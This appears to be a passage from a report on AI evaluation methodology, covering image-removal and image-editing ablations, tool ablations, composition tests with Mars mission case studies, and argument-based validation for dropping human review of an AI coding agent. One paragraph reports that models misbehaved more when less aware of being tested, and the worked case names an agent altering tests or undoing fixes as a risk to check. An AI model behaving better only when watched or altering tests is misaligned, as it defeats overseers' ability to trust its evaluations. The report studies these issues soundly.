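Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking a question without its image. In one, they removed the image and changed nothing else. In the other, they told the model the image was missing and asked for its best guess and a reason. GPT-5.1, the only model in this comparison, did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

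The researchers suggest that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues in the question. They think that without that instruction, it answers as if it had the image, making up a description that fits and using patterns in the benchmark that it would not use in a deliberate guess. They inferred this from the scores and did not examine what happened inside the model. Asking the model for a reason, or making it more cautious about answering, could also have lowered the score.

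Removing the questions that models can guess from a benchmark will still leave some that models can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet three of the models in *Mirage* answered 45–50% of its questions without images.

Without images, Gemini 3 Pro also did better when the prompt named the benchmark. The prompts in the main experiment named it, and most told the model that it had to select an answer, so the 70–80% might have been lower without this wording.

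The right wording for an ablation test depends on the claim being tested. To learn whether a score requires the image, a tester should remove the image and change nothing else. If the question is whether a medical system is safe when an upload fails, the tester should let the model decline and count that as the correct response.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair, B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models. Each model first takes the benchmark without images. The tester then deletes every question that any model answered correctly, and the models take the remaining questions with the images. The researchers applied B-Clean to three models and three benchmarks, and it deleted about three-quarters of the questions in each benchmark.

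| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on the first two benchmarks. The paper cites this as a sign that non-visual clues had inflated the original rankings. But the gaps after cleaning are only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so the new order could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative.

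B-Clean also deletes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 58% of them (1 − 0.75³), and B-Clean would delete those questions. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, would help separate luck from real clues.

The remaining questions are not a fair sample either. All three models got them wrong without the image, so they may include more questions with misleading wording or an incorrect official answer. On MicroVQA, which has up to five options, the models' scores after cleaning were close to the 20% expected from guessing. This could mean the models can barely interpret microscope images, or that the cleaning left mostly bad questions.

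If someone adds another model later, the cleaned scores are also unfair to the models that took part in the cleaning, because questions that only the new model can answer without images would still be in the test.

### Questions chosen because they need the image

Experts can instead pick out the questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested six models on questions from two medical journals. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA questions. Clinicians then helped select 175 NEJM questions that they agreed required the image.

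On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, where guessing would score 20%. After correcting for guessing, 38% of its score remained without the image, so the image mattered a great deal, but the model could also get some answers another way. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which was reasonable.

Another test helped locate the other source. The researchers kept the correct answer but replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more options, reaching 20.0% when they replaced all four. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. GPT-5's advantage over guessing without the image therefore depended on the original wrong options. It may have recognised the set from training, or learned which diagnosis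 is usually correct when those options appear together.

### Changing the image instead of removing it

Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. The scores are also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and since the correct answers differ, its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have changed its answer in response to the image on at least 35% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

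A swap needs a control because a model may change its answer even when the correct answer stays the same. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with other patients' and kept the question the same. Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, but they also changed 18–26% when it did not.

More precise edits can show what in the image a model is using. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to erase lesions and fill the gaps with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. Their measure was:

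evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images where the model does not report the lesion − the same share for control images

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the same answer or only detects editing scores 0. Nine recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They answered correctly on 83–89% of images with lesions but also reported a finding on 41–62% of the 219 images from which the software had erased the lesion.

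In interim results, medical specialists judged that the finding had been erased from only 20 of 36 edited images. The models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on those 20 images (95% interval 31.7 to 56.1), perhaps because of the surrounding tissue or a visible instrument.

When the researchers showed the models plain grey images instead, none of the nine reported a finding in any of 183 cases. Someone who ran only that test might have concluded that the models were looking at the lesions.

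If a model still scores highly without the information that the intended capability needs, then a high score does not require that capability. Such a result resembles a vacuous pass in formal verification. A fall in the score is much weaker evidence, because it shows that the model used something in the missing information but not that it used the intended part in the intended way. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), scores fall by 34–61 points without images, even on the easiest questions. The questions therefore can't be answered from text alone, but the fall does not show how the models use the images. Even a model that reads every image correctly may not help patients, as the medical-advice trial found for models with the right medical knowledge.

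Ye and colleagues found a similar limit in training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry questions, using the real diagrams in some runs and grey squares in others. When they tested the model with real diagrams, training on real diagrams had raised accuracy by 23.8 points and training on grey squares had raised it by 12.5. Both gains almost disappeared when they removed the test images. The model needed diagrams during the test to benefit from its training, but training without them still produced about half of the improvement.

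A model can also be trained to pass a perturbation test. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images edited in the same way, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each showing the same patient with and without a polyp. It was no better at telling the two frames apart than it had been before this training.

In safety tests, the cues to remove are those that reveal the test, because they should not affect the model's behaviour. Developers want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, both from 2025, found that models misbehaved somewhat more when they were less aware of being tested. A good result is therefore stronger evidence if it holds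 with fewer cues, although developers cannot be sure they have removed them all.

### Removing a component

Developers of AI agents often remove one tool and treat the fall in the score as that tool's contribution. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that this can be misleading. Their agent answers questions by writing database queries. It is given business terms for the data instead of the real names of the tables and columns. One of its tools, a translator, turns a structured request into a query, and the agent can see the real names only in that query.

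Removing the translator therefore takes away both its translations and the agent's view of the names. To separate the two, the researchers also tested a lookup tool that supplies the names but translates nothing. They ran every version three times. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro were:

| Databases | Tasks solved with the translator | Tasks solved with the lookup tool | Tasks solved with neither |
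|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| SQLite, with meaningless names | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% |

On BigQuery, removing the translator cost only 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. An ordinary ablation would have suggested that the tool hardly mattered. The lookup tool reveals two large effects that nearly cancel:

64.8 − 58.2 = (64.8 − 83.1) + (83.1 − 58.2) = −18.3 + 24.9

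The agent gained 24.9 points from seeing the names and lost 18.3 by having to get them through the translator.

Khoeurn and colleagues also measured the capability that the translator was supposed to supply. They counted what share of the columns needed for a correct query the agent had seen before answering. On BigQuery, the agent had seen 92% of them with the translator, 95% with the lookup tool and 75% with neither. The translator and the lookup tool gave the agent almost the same information, so something else must explain most of the 18.3 points. The agent often used the translator several times and then wrote the query by hand anyway.

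The SQLite results show how redundancy can hide a component's role. The real names resembled the business terms, so the agent could usually guess them. Replacing the names with codes such as `c_06e4c` prevented this guessing and cut success without either tool from 76.8% to 22.2%. The translator now looked essential, although it worked no better than before and the lookup tool still beat it.

The A320's spoilers had a similar backup. An engineer who disconnected the wheel-speed signal and landed on a dry runway would see the spoilers extend as usual, because the load on the landing gear was enough to trigger them. To detect the backup, the engineer would have to disconnect each signal separately and then both together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents. An ablation result holds only for the configuration tested, and checking whether two components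 depend on each other requires testing the combinations.

Removing a component can also cause damage unrelated to its purpose. One way to check for this is to count the errors the component was meant to prevent, as well as measuring the score. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes an agent with a component that blocks invalid or repeatedly ineffective actions. Without it, 16 more tasks ended in the worst possible score, −100. In 12 of them, the score dropped to −100 at the flagged action, which is good evidence that the component had been working as intended.

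*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a less convincing case. Removing the step in which an agent verifies its own actions lowered the score by two points on 49 tasks, but the losses did not trace back to a missing check. Each version ran only once. In Khoeurn and colleagues' experiments, about a fifth of tasks changed outcome between two runs of the same agent, so a difference of two tasks in 49 is very weak evidence that the step helps.

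### Dropping a requirement

Coding agents often write tests without being required to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this helps them solve the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A comparison between models suggested that it might not. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. But the models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new tests, and compared each model's results under the different instructions.

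The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For three of the models, changing the instructions substantially affected the amount of computation or the number of model calls. A developer who cares only about the score could therefore save money by choosing the cheaper instructions.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from writing tests, because the agents started or stopped writing test files as instructed on just 37–93% of tasks, depending on the model. If writing tests raised the success rate by five points, but the instructions changed behaviour on only 37% of tasks, the overall score would change by less than two points.

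The agents could also check their work in other ways, such as running the project's existing tests. Their own test files contained more print statements than assertions, so agents were often using these files to see what the code was doing. An agent without a test file can still do that by running the code directly.

This experiment measured whether the code passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A software project may also want new tests to catch bugs introduced later. If its agents stopped writing tests, the project would lose that protection without any change in the benchmark score.

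## Tests of whether the parts work together

A *composition test* checks whether parts that each meet their own requirement also work together, whereas an ablation removes a part from a working whole. Composition tests are needed because people can't build or check large targets in one piece. Engineers split a spacecraft into programs and components that separate teams can build, test early and repair one at a time. AI developers measure an agent's searching, coding and writing separately for the same reasons.

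The split is sound if, whenever every part meets its requirement and the parts are joined correctly, the whole meets the target:

P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, J ⊢ R

The whole should meet its target (R) if each part meets its requirement (each P), the parts are joined correctly (J), and the assumptions about the world are true (K in Jackson and Zave's scheme). It can miss the target because one of these conditions is false, or because R does not follow even when all of them are true. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because one part did not meet its requirement. It probably lost the Mars Polar Lander that December because the requirements set for the parts left out one that was needed.

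### Two losses at Mars

During its nine-month journey, the Orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that kept it steady. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a file of thruster data in the wrong units. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program that produced the file used pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software treated each thruster firing as less than a quarter of its true size. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated. The navigators planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point.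 Later calculations put that distance at 57 km, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80 km.

The navigators noticed a problem with the files within a week of first using them. But they could measure the spacecraft's motion directly only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to that line. The Orbiter's software used the correct units and sent its own figures to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. Comparing those figures with the files early on might have exposed the error.

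Checking the file against its specification would have been enough to find the fault. An end-to-end test could also have found it, without anyone having to suspect that file, but the board saw no sign that anyone had completed one. In NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed both missions, blames the missing test, not the original mistake.

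The Polar Lander is a better example of an unsound split. It had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs, and its software shut down the descent engines when any sensor registered contact in two successive readings, 10 milliseconds apart. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs, at about 1,500 metres, could briefly trigger a sensor, so a system-level requirement forbade the software to use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. According to JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the more detailed software requirements omitted this restriction.

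The software could therefore store a false contact signal at 1,500 metres and never clear it. At 40 metres it would check the sensor, find it working normally, act on the stored signal and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second instead of 2.4. Nobody tested for this, either in the software alone or in the whole system. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice under Martian conditions, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, called the evidence for this explanation compelling but added that no flight data confirmed it.

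If testers derive a test of the combined parts only from the requirements for each part, the test will miss anything those requirements leave out. A test based on the overall goal, a gentle landing, and run from the moment the legs unfold might have found the fault.

### What accumulated error predicts

A whole can do much worse than its parts even when they work together perfectly. Suppose a task has ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is:

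0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Accumulated error can therefore explain a success rate of 60% but not one of 30%, which would be a sign of a problem with how the parts work together.

Errors are not always independent. If the same difficult cases cause several steps to fail, the whole succeeds more than 60% of the time, up to 95%. If no two steps ever fail on the same case, the whole succeeds only 50% of the time (1 − 10 × 0.05). A result slightly below 60% could therefore reflect only how errors are spread across cases. If the result is below 50% by more than sampling error can explain, some steps that would have succeeded alone must be failing in combination.

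The comparison also requires the same kind of score for the parts and the whole, which published results do not always provide.

### Robots that learn single skills

*ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies, programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements, on a one-armed and a two-armed robot. Each policy learned from 100 human demonstrations of each of 30 single-skill tasks. Some tasks tested a movement, such as pouring or stacking, and others tested an instruction, such as picking an object by colour or leaving one out. The researchers then tested the policies on those tasks and on 24 new ones that combined the skills, with ten physical trials per task.

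With partial credit for each stage reached, the best policy, Pi0.5, fell from 83% on the single skills to 30% on the combined tasks with the one-armed robot, and from 80% to 43% with the two-armed one. It fully completed about 16% of the combined tasks, but that figure isn't directly comparable to the single-skill scores because it excludes partial credit.

If errors on each skill were independent, the rate of complete success on a combined task would be roughly the product of the success rates on its parts. On the one-armed robot, Pi0.5 completed 46% of the movement tasks and 94% of the instruction tasks. A combined task that needed one movement and two instructions would then have a predicted success rate of 0.46 × 0.94², or about 41%, well above the observed 15.8%. With two movements and two instructions, the prediction would be 19%. On the two-armed robot, one movement and three instructions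 would give 16%, close to the observed 16.7%. The combined tasks differ in how many skills they need, so these averages do not show how much of the drop comes from combining skills. Wu and colleagues release the data from their trials, so someone could make the prediction for each task separately.

Their own measure of compositional failure attributes 74% of Pi0.5's shortfall on the one-armed robot to combination. This is probably too high, because the measure compares the whole with the average of its parts:

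share due to combination = (average score of parts − score of whole) ÷ (1 − score of whole)

The formula gives (0.95 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40, or 88%, when applied to complete successes in the ten-step example, even though accumulated error is the only problem. Giving partial credit reduces this distortion but may not remove it.

### Several bugs in one program

In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' performance with what independent errors would predict. They built larger coding tasks by combining existing problems. In one set, a model had to repair two or three bugs whose fixes touched the same files. In another, it had to prove that a chain of functions met its specification. They kept a task only if every problem in it was still unsolved and a combined reference solution passed the final check, which showed that the task was solvable.

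The predictions below assume independent errors, with each model's success rate on one problem applied to every problem in the task.

| Task and model | One problem | Two problems: predicted, observed | Three problems: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 19%, 17.5% | 8%, 6.5% |
| Bugs, Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 67%, 61.5% | 55%, 43.5% |
| Bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100%, 86.5% | 100%, 78.6% |
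| Proofs, Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 77%, 69.6% | 68%, 57.9% |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 88%, 69.0% | 83%, 35.0% |

Accumulated error explains the results of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Kimi K3 fell short of every prediction, but with 100 to 200 tasks per level, each shortfall could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Kimi K3 at single proofs but much worse at chains of three, so a developer who chose between them by single-proof score would have picked the weaker model for chains.

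Neither model solved any chain of ten. If errors were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would be expected to solve 54% of them and Kimi K3 28%. In 19 of those tasks, the verifier accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's answer even though the model had left out required parts of the specification, much like the vacuous passes in TLA+.

Fang and colleagues also counted how many of each model's failures on combined bugs involved only bugs the model could repair separately. The share was 8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 39% for Kimi K3. It was necessarily 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved every single-bug task.

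These failures may not have come from one repair breaking another. The model received one list of failing tests and wasn't told how many bugs there were or given a description of each, so it also had to work out which failures had the same cause. The single-bug tasks hardly tested that skill. In the formula's terms, the problem may be a missing P rather than a false J.

### Both facts right, the combined question wrong

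A model may correctly state that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, but still fail to give the birth year of the book's author. Ofir Press and colleagues documented this *compositionality gap* in GPT-3 models in 2022. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose two steps it answers correctly.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found the gap in newer models too. The models answered short two-step questions, such as finding a landmark's country and then that country's capital, or finding a word's opposite and then translating it into Spanish. On four such tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which had about 400 times as many parameters.

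The gap can include failures of recall as well as failures of combination. It excludes questions on which the model got a step wrong, but a single correct answer can be lucky. Suppose a model recalls each fact correctly on 80% of attempts, at random. After answering both steps of a question correctly, it will recall both facts again only 64% of the time. The gap would then be 36% even if the model never failed to combine the facts it recalled.

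Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to remove this luck. Each of their 390 questions requires a model to use 2 to 11 facts, for example to put historical events in order or count forward in time. A question counts only if the model gets each fact right however the researchers phrase the question about it, and answers each sub-question correctly when asked separately. They then measure the share of the remaining questions that the model still gets wrong.

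The first screen removed 15–44% of the questions that the second would have admitted, but lowered the failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Lucky answers therefore explain a small part of the gap in these models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. On screened questions with two facts, three models that knew individual facts similarly well failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. With about eight facts, two of the three failed on every question and the other failed on 81%. The samples were small, with 17 to 25 questions per model for two facts and at most 37 for eight.

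A model can reliably know eight dates without being able to sort them, and the screens do not test sorting separately. Yu and colleagues came closer to isolating this ability by giving one model invented facts in the prompt, so it had nothing to remember. The model answered all the sub-questions correctly for 36 of 165 questions. The paper reports that it still failed 88.9% of those 36 full questions, but the paper's results by question type add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Either figure shows that recall was not the main obstacle. The model may have lacked an operation such as sorting, or been unable to combine it with the others.

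### Why perfect parts do not guarantee the whole

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, worked out what accuracy on single steps implies for the whole. If ε is the error rate on single steps, then:

chance that the whole fails ≤ C × ε

C is the largest of a set of ratios, one for each situation. Each ratio is the number of times the situation is expected to come up in an error-free run of the whole task, divided by its share of the single-step test. If the test contains situations in the same proportions as a ten-step task, C is 10. With a 5% error rate on the test, the whole task can then fail up to 50% of the time, the same limit as before.

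The guarantee is much weaker when the single-step test matches the full task poorly. Suppose one situation comes up about once in every run of the task but makes up only a thousandth of the test. A model that always fails in that situation, and only there, would score 99.9% on the test but fail most runs.

Under the formula, a single-step error of exactly zero guarantees success only if every situation in the whole task has some chance of appearing in the single-step test. He and colleagues point out that this condition cannot be met when a task branches. A cook who can follow each of three recipes may still burn something when all three pans need attention at once. A test of one recipe at a time never presents that situation, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the cook can handle it.

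The inference from single steps to the whole task would be sound if the model performed each step equally well whether or not it had other steps left to do. Testing more single steps cannot establish this, so it has to be assumed. A measured score of 100% also doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. A hundred single-step trials without a mistake are still consistent with an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a task with ten independent steps would fail 26% of the time.

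### Skills that fail beside one another

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests almost exactly this assumption. It gives language models new skills as *soft prompts*, short blocks of learned numbers placed before the input while the model stays unchanged. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. The researchers trained each skill separately, then placed two blocks together and asked for the combined result.

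When the model had to apply both skills in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% across seven combinations of model and task. When it applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other in a second call, accuracy was 88–100%. For the digit skills, accuracy in one call was significantly below the product of the two skills' separate accuracies for all 27 pairs on all four models tested. The second call gives the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so comparing one call with two does not isolate the cause of the difference. The comparison does show that the same skills can succeed or fail depending on how they are combined.

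The position of a block explains some of the failures. An empty gap between a skill and its input was enough to disable most skills. The researchers therefore retrained the skills with random or neutral material inserted. On the smallest model, every skill then scored 100% alone and kept working when neutral material was inserted. If errors were independent, pairs of skills would also have scored 100%, but their median accuracy was 0.3%.

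Training a skill together with the blocks it would later work with raised median accuracy to 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. When the researchers replaced those blocks with separately trained ones for the same operations, each at least 90% accurate alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Requiring at least 90% accuracy on an operation was therefore too weak to make blocks interchangeable. Engineers would add an interface specification, but nobody yet knows how to write one for a block of learned numbers.

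These tests used artificial tasks and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and most AI agents load their skills as written instructions. Written versions of six record-editing skills did better, coming within 10 points of two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs with the largest model.

### Training that improves combination

Models that fail to combine skills can often be trained to do so. He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations made the model better at them but barely improved its performance on sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. The same pattern appeared in a small test with software tools, where some requests needed one call and others several.

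Single-skill training helped more in Fang and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts and tested it on new tasks.

| Training | One bug | Two bugs: predicted, observed | Three bugs: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 20%, 18.3% | 9%, 7.4% |
| Single bugs only | 63.4% | 40%, 42.7% | 25%, 8.7% |
| One, two and three bugs | 66.9% | 45%, 52.4% | 30%, 12.5% |

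After training on single bugs, the model repaired pairs about as often as expected if its errors on each bug were independent, so getting better at single bugs was enough to improve its repair of pairs. Training on combinations of bugs raised the rate for pairs further, to slightly above the expected rate. Neither kind of training helped much with three bugs. The two papers' results may differ because each step in a sequence of insertions depends on the one before, while many bugs can be repaired separately.

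Letting a model work through its steps also helps. In *Composition Collapse*, step-by-step reasoning cut the failure rate on screened questions by a factor of three to five. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model, and 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. The difference between DeepSeek's models was smaller, 31% against 41%. A compositionality gap measured on immediate answers may therefore be a poor guide to how a system performs when it can write out its reasoning.

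### When the whole succeeds although a part fails

Multiplying the parts' success rates assumes that the whole needs every part, but designers often add spares. The Polar Lander needed only one of its three leg sensors to detect the ground. If each sensor had independently missed 5% of landings, all three would have missed the same landing about once in 8,000. The same rule made a false signal more likely, because any one sensor could stop the engines. If each sensor had an independent 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one would be 14%.

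Some tasks tolerate errors because the final answer does not depend on every part. In one set of *CodeWalk* tasks, a model chooses one of seven labels for how quickly a program's running time grows with its input. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 68.8% of single pieces of code correctly. If its errors were independent, it would label all the pieces of a ten-piece program correctly about 2% of the time, but it labelled 35% of such programs correctly. It would probably have mislabelled at least one piece in most of these programs if it had labelled the pieces separately. Some of the correct labels may be guesses, and others may be right because the slowest pieces determined the answer.

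A model may also reach an answer without taking the steps its testers intended. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a Llama 3 model as it answered two-step questions. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, they could detect the opposite before the translation appeared. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director. Their method can miss information stored in another form, but a correct answer to a two-step question is still weak evidence that the model took each step.

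Success on a whole task is limited evidence that each part works. He and colleagues show that success on whole tasks guarantees accuracy on the first step if a mistake there always ruins the result. But if another part can do the same job, or the final answer can be right despite an error in one step, a system can keep passing after one part has stopped working.

### What one passed combination says about others

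Engineers can test a spacecraft in the one configuration it flies in, but an agent with 20 skills can use them in 380 ordered pairs, 6,840 ordered triples and 116,280 ordered sequences of four, not counting variations in the inputs.

The experiments give little reason to assume that success on one combination of skills will carry over to others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* replicated an earlier study's test and found accuracy of about 13% with two skills in one order and 44–90% in the other. Repairing a set of combinations raised accuracy on them to 90.4%, but accuracy was only 10.4% when a skill from outside the repair came first. Yu and colleagues used training to cut the failure rate on four-fact questions by 45 to 62 points, but it helped little on questions with numbers of facts that the training had left out.

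Testers can learn about untried combinations by testing a random sample of those that users will need. If 300 sampled combinations all pass, the failure rate across the whole set is probably below 1%. This estimate does not cover combinations that include a skill added to the library afterwards. A new version of an old skill counts as an addition, even if it passes the same individual test.

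## Combining the evidence in a decision

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system usually has several kinds of evidence, often from studies that others ran for other purposes. A company might have a benchmark score, a correlation between that benchmark and another, and a small trial of an older model. Before combining them, it has to work out which part of the decision each one supports.

### From a score to a decision

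Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a method for this called *argument-based validation*. The tester writes out each step from the score to the decision, finds the step with the weakest support, and tests it. Suppose a college uses an algebra test to decide which students can start calculus and which must take a remedial course first. The decision depends on four steps:

- **Scoring:** The markers apply the right rules to the answers.
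- **Generalisation:** A student would get a similar score on other questions of the same kind.
- **Extrapolation:** Students who do well on such questions also do well in calculus.
- **Decision:** Low scorers do better if they take the remedial course first.

The college could have excellent evidence for the first three steps and still be wrong about the fourth. If the remedial course is useless, low scorers lose a term, even though the test predicted their calculus grades correctly. The college could check whether the remedial course helps by randomly assigning borderline students to it or to calculus.

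*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's method to machine learning and adds that a more general conclusion needs more extensive evidence. For example, showing that a model reasons well takes more evidence than showing that it can answer questions like those in a benchmark.

An argument with several uncertain steps is weaker than its weakest step, because doubts accumulate across the steps just as errors do across the steps of a task. Kane's remark that a chain of reasoning "is only as strong as its weakest link" therefore overstates the strength of such an argument.

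The steps also have to connect. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that different groups often produce evidence about AI in separate studies, and someone else combines it later. One study might show that a benchmark predicts how well models repair Python programs, and another that maintainers of Java projects accept most repairs that pass their tests. Even if both studies are sound, together they don't show that maintainers of Python projects would accept a high-scoring model's work.

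### A worked case: repairs without review

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to fix software faults, and an engineer reviews every fix. The agent's fixes now pass the firm's test suite 95% of the time, so a manager proposes dropping the review. (All the firm's figures are invented.) The proposal depends on six steps:

| Step | Cheap test that could refute it | Result that would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
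| The suite rejects bad fixes | Run it on 40 deliberately wrong fixes | More than two pass |
| Fixes that pass behave correctly | Have engineers examine 100 of them closely | So many are wrong that routine review pays for itself |
| The agent does as well on new faults | Try it on faults reported after its training data ends | Its pass rate falls by more than 10 points |
| It works safely unattended | Run it for two weeks on a copy of the live system, with many faults open at once | It undoes earlier fixes or alters the tests |
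| The firm can reverse a bad fix quickly | Insert a harmless fault and time the response | Reversal takes more than an hour |
| Dropping review leaves the firm better off | Randomly assign fixes to review or no review for three months | Extra faults cost more than the time saved |

The best test to run first is not always the one most likely to refute the proposal, because the tests differ in cost. Suppose the close examination takes 50 hours and has a 40% chance of refuting the proposal, while the randomised trial takes 600 hours and has a 50% chance. If the firm stops at the first refutation, the expected costs are:

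- examination first: 50 + 0.6 × 600 = 410 hours
- trial first: 600 + 0.5 × 50 = 625 hours

When the results are independent, the cheapest order is to start with the lowest value of cost ÷ chance of refutation.

The engineers first run the suite on the 40 wrong fixes, and six pass. All six contain security holes, which the suite doesn't check for. Such holes are a realistic worry, since Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research that found vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of the solutions from code-generation systems. The firm adds a security scanner and tries 40 new wrong fixes, and only one passes.

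Next, the engineers examine 100 of the agent's passing fixes and count only those that behave wrongly, whereas METR's maintainers also judged style. They find four, one among 40 fixes to web page layout and three among 60 fixes to other code. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How much evidence is enough

Routine review costs the firm $50 per fix and catches three-quarters of the wrong ones. It pays for itself when the error rate is above this level:

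break-even error rate = cost of review ÷ (share of errors caught × cost of an error)

The firm can also calculate how many correct fixes in a row would show that the true failure rate is lower, using the rule that a rate of up to about 3 ÷ n is still possible after n cases with no failures.

| Type of code | Cost of a wrong fix | Break-even error rate | Correct fixes needed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
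| Page layout | $200 | 33% | about 9 |
| Ordinary code | $5,000 | 1.3% | about 225 |
| Payments | $50,000 | 0.13% | about 2,250 |

In ordinary code, 5% of the fixes were wrong. At that rate, review costs $50 per fix and prevents about $188 of damage (0.05 × 0.75 × $5,000), so the firm should keep it. In page layout, one of 40 fixes was wrong. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 13%, far below 33%, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision.

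The firm therefore narrows the proposal to page layout. It still has to test the agent on new layout faults, run it unattended on a copy of the site and practise reversing a bad fix, but these tests take only a few days of its engineers' time. It can skip the randomised trial, because if reviewing 80 layout fixes a month takes half an hour each, the trial's 600 hours would equal 15 months of saved review time.

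Even if all of the firm's 200 fixes a month were to payment code, collecting 2,250 would take nearly a year. By then the firm would probably have replaced the model and would need to start again, so it is better off keeping the review for payment code.

Delay can also cause harm, so regulators grant accelerated approval to some drugs before they know whether the drugs help patients live longer. An early decision is easier to defend if it is reversible and evidence continues to arrive afterwards. For example, a firm can restore a web page in minutes, but it may never recover a customer's stolen data.

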